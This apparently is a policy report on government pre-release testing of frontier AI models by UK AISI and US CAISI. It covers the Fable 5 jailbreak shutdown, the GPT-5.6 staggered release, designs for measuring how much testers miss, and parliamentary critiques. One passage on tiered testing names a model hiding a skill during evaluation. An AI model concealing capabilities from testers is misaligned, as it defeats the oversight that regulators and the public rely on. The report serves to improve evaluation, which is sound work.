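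In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, private testers found the jailbreak that led to the model being taken offline. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days earlier. It either missed the problem or found it and didn't say so publicly.

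The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that independent evaluations encourage developers to make their best efforts on safety. A company that expects a government test may fix more weaknesses beforehand. Testers will then find fewer, and their findings will not include the ones already fixed. A falling number of findings could therefore mean that the programme is working, or that the testers have run out of ideas.

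### Studies that could make the comparison

In sealed parallel testing, the developer and the government test the same version of a model for the same length of time, without seeing each other's results. Each team gives its findings to a referee, who opens both sets together and counts how many only the government found. UK AISI already writes down its methods and the form of its results before it gets a model, so it would be well prepared. The main difficulty is that the developer needs to know about a dangerous weakness before the study ends, so the teams would need a rule that anyone who finds one records it with the referee and then tells the developer immediately.

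Both teams would also need the same access. If the government could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the developer's red team couldn't, the study would partly measure the value of that information.

In another design, the developer plants known faults in a test copy of the model and tells only the referee where they are. If the government's team found 15 of 20 planted faults (invented numbers), its detection rate would be 75%. Configuration errors that let harmful material past a filter would be realistic faults to plant, since UK AISI has found real ones. The method works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones, and the developer must ensure the weakened copy never reaches customers.

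Staggering the government's access to models would come closest to a medical trial. The government would randomly choose which models to test before launch and which to test a month after. Researchers would compare how many serious weaknesses outsiders found in each group during the first month after launch. There are too few frontier models for this to give a clear answer quickly, and no responsible official would leave a highly dangerous model untested for the sake of a study.

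A less drastic version would vary the order in which topics are tested within each model. Government testers might examine fraud and hacking in the first two weeks and extremism and privacy later, then reverse the order for the next model. Testing five models on eight topics each would give 40 comparisons instead of five, although results from the same model would be related.

An uplift study can come closer to measuring harm than these designs, none of which measures it directly. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As a hypothetical example, if one in ten people in the internet group had succeeded, about one in three in the AI group would have. AISI could run such a study before and after a safeguard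 is repaired. If the repair worked, the two groups' odds should be closer in the second study.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Two teams that test the same model separately can also estimate how many weaknesses neither found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count the marked ones in the next.

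All the numbers in this example are invented. Team A finds 40 weaknesses, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team B has found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the weaknesses in the model, its 30 findings imply a total of 100:

total ≈ (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different weaknesses, so about 42 remain unfound.

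This estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 shared findings. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, gives about 97 weaknesses, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129. So about 7 to 71 weaknesses could still be unfound.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will probably try well-known attacks first and find many of the same easy cases. Suppose the model really has 20 easy weaknesses and 150 hard ones:

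| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A finds | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Team B finds | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Both find | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 15 × 12 / 9 = 20 | 25 × 18 / 3 = 150 | 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 |

The teams' overall results are the same as before, but the model has 170 weaknesses and 112 remain unfound, not 42. The easy cases inflate the overlap, which makes the teams look more thorough than they are. Estimating the easy and hard weaknesses separately gives the right answer here. However, real testers would have to sort their findings by difficulty, and three shared hard cases are very few to base an estimate on.

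The estimate can also be too high if the teams have different expertise. If team A knows biology and team B knows hacking, they will share few findings even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. The result also depends on what counts as the same weakness. If a strict judge decided that only six of the 12 shared findings matched, the estimate would double to 200.

There may be no fixed number of jailbreaks, since attackers can keep inventing new ones. Testers would do better to count classes of weakness, such as ways of disguising a request, and to treat the estimate as a warning about how much they have missed.

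### Releases that governments delayed or restricted

The launch of GPT-5.6 in summer 2026 is the strongest known case of a government changing a model's release. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government individually approved the roughly 20 partners that could use the preview. It cleared the wider release after CAISI had tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the centre's questions. News of the clearance came on 8 July, 12 days after the restricted launch.

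It is much less certain that a test result caused the restriction. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) relays a report that the request followed concerns at two White House offices, and adds that the government had no standard framework for assessing models at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI had presented its plans and the models' capabilities to the government before the launch, so officials may have acted on what the company told them. CAISI's tests are more likely to have influenced when the restriction ended, but the centre hasn't published its findings.

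The 12 days may have prevented some harm, because intelligence agencies could look for threats before hostile users had the model. But OpenAI warned that such a process also keeps new models from developers, businesses and the cybersecurity professionals who would use them for defence. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to "the government picking the customers". A changed decision shows that a government has influence, but not whether the change did any good.

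That question matters even more for Fable 5, which was offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, attackers could get the same help elsewhere and the shutdown gave very little protection.

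Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument. The administration, however, held that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business. A government tester could settle the disagreement by giving the same hacking tasks to the jailbroken Fable 5, to Mythos 5 and to a few weaker models. It could publish the scores without describing the jailbreak.

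CAISI's known role in both cases came near the end, when officials were deciding whether to lift a restriction. Its work may have got two products back to customers sooner. That is a real benefit, but people who ask about government testing usually want to know whether it stops dangerous releases.

No UK AISI result is publicly known to have delayed a model's launch. The institute can't block a launch, so any delay would be the company's decision, and the company might not say why. The institute's findings have led developers to repair their safeguards, and its advice contributed to the prime minister's warning about AI development.

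### Outside reviews

British parliamentary committees have looked at the institute's position twice in recent months. On 13 October 2026 a House of Commons committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from UK AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee agreed a report four weeks later.

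*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's protections. They include no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims and no power to stop unsafe development. The Society for Computers & Law summarises the evidence in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers told MPs they wouldn't release an unsafe model, but each company applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold.

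The committee thinks highly of UK AISI's expertise and wants the institute to supply the technical evidence while ministers decide which risks are acceptable. A separate regulator would enforce those decisions and could delay or ban a deployment.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view in September. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's finding that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

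These reviews are good evidence about missing powers but weaker evidence about how much the existing programme achieves, because witnesses can't tell MPs how many weaknesses the companies would have missed without it. The Commons committee plans a long inquiry, so it could ask UK AISI each year how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many the developer already knew about, and how many were still present on retesting. The institute could supply these totals without naming a company or describing an attack.

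The US benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, so outsiders are mostly limited to examining how the process is set up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

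The federation accepts that an outside assessor would add time and expense. But if one of these centres also tested some of the models, the government would have a second set of findings to compare with the NSA's and could estimate what both had missed. Without a second team, an agency that wrongly clears a model may not learn of its mistake until someone uses the model in an attack.

### The main criticisms

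Critics worry that government tests give the public false reassurance. UK AISI's reports are unlikely to do this, because the institute says that its evaluations can't certify that a model is safe. The risk is greater when the public hears about a test only from the developer, as happened with CAISI's test of Fable 5's safeguards.

The order of testing can also falsely reassure government. Under UK AISI's tiered plan from 2024, a model that does badly on the quick automated tests because of weak elicitation, or because it hides a skill, might never reach expert testing. The institute listed such false negatives as an open question. It could estimate how common they are by giving the full expert tests to a few randomly chosen models that raised no concern in the first round.

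Another common complaint is that testers get too little time before release. In 2024, UK AISI was considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that closely resembles the final model. This might work well for dangerous capabilities if little training remained, but it would work less well for safeguards, which a developer may still be changing in the last week. Testers could study capabilities on the proxy and keep the final days for the safeguards.

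After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic promised US government partners expanded early access to its most significant models and their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside the evaluators. Some oppose giving evaluators more time before launch. White House adviser David Sacks has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Useful testing can also continue after launch for most models, though not for open-weight ones.

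The criticism that UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill became much more pressing in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to the two companies' newest models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. In a letter cited in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, UK AISI said Anthropic had stated that only organisations in the US could use Mythos 5.1.

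The government replied in October, when AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. He didn't name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was one of them. The institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so it did get access to at least one of OpenAI's newer models. Narayan cautioned that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

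The White House, rather than the developers, may have been the main obstacle. It had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. A British law on access would help if a company refused for commercial reasons, but it couldn't make the US government agree. The law could also change UK AISI's relations with the companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes UK AISI as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator, as the Commons committee proposes, would let the institute remain a technical partner, though developers would know that UK AISI's findings could be used against them.

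Finally, critics say that these programmes neglect harms outside national security. Tests on a cyber range don't show whether a model repeats the biases in its training data, exposes personal information, or plays a part in decisions that people don't know they can challenge. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists all three among the human-rights committee's concerns.

The criticism applies most to the American centre, because its mandate focuses on cyber, biological and chemical threats. UK AISI has done more on other subjects, including a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. The EU has given one of its six testing contracts to a consortium that covers discrimination.

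Governments can reasonably reply that many of these harms depend on how an organisation uses a model. A model that translates letters fairly might still rank job applicants unfairly, and a test before release would reveal little about how an employer will later use it. Regulators who can inspect the employer are better placed to find the problem. But they need the powers and skills to do so, and the human-rights committee thinks the UK's current arrangements fall short. It wants a single independent body to oversee AI companies and take complaints from the public.
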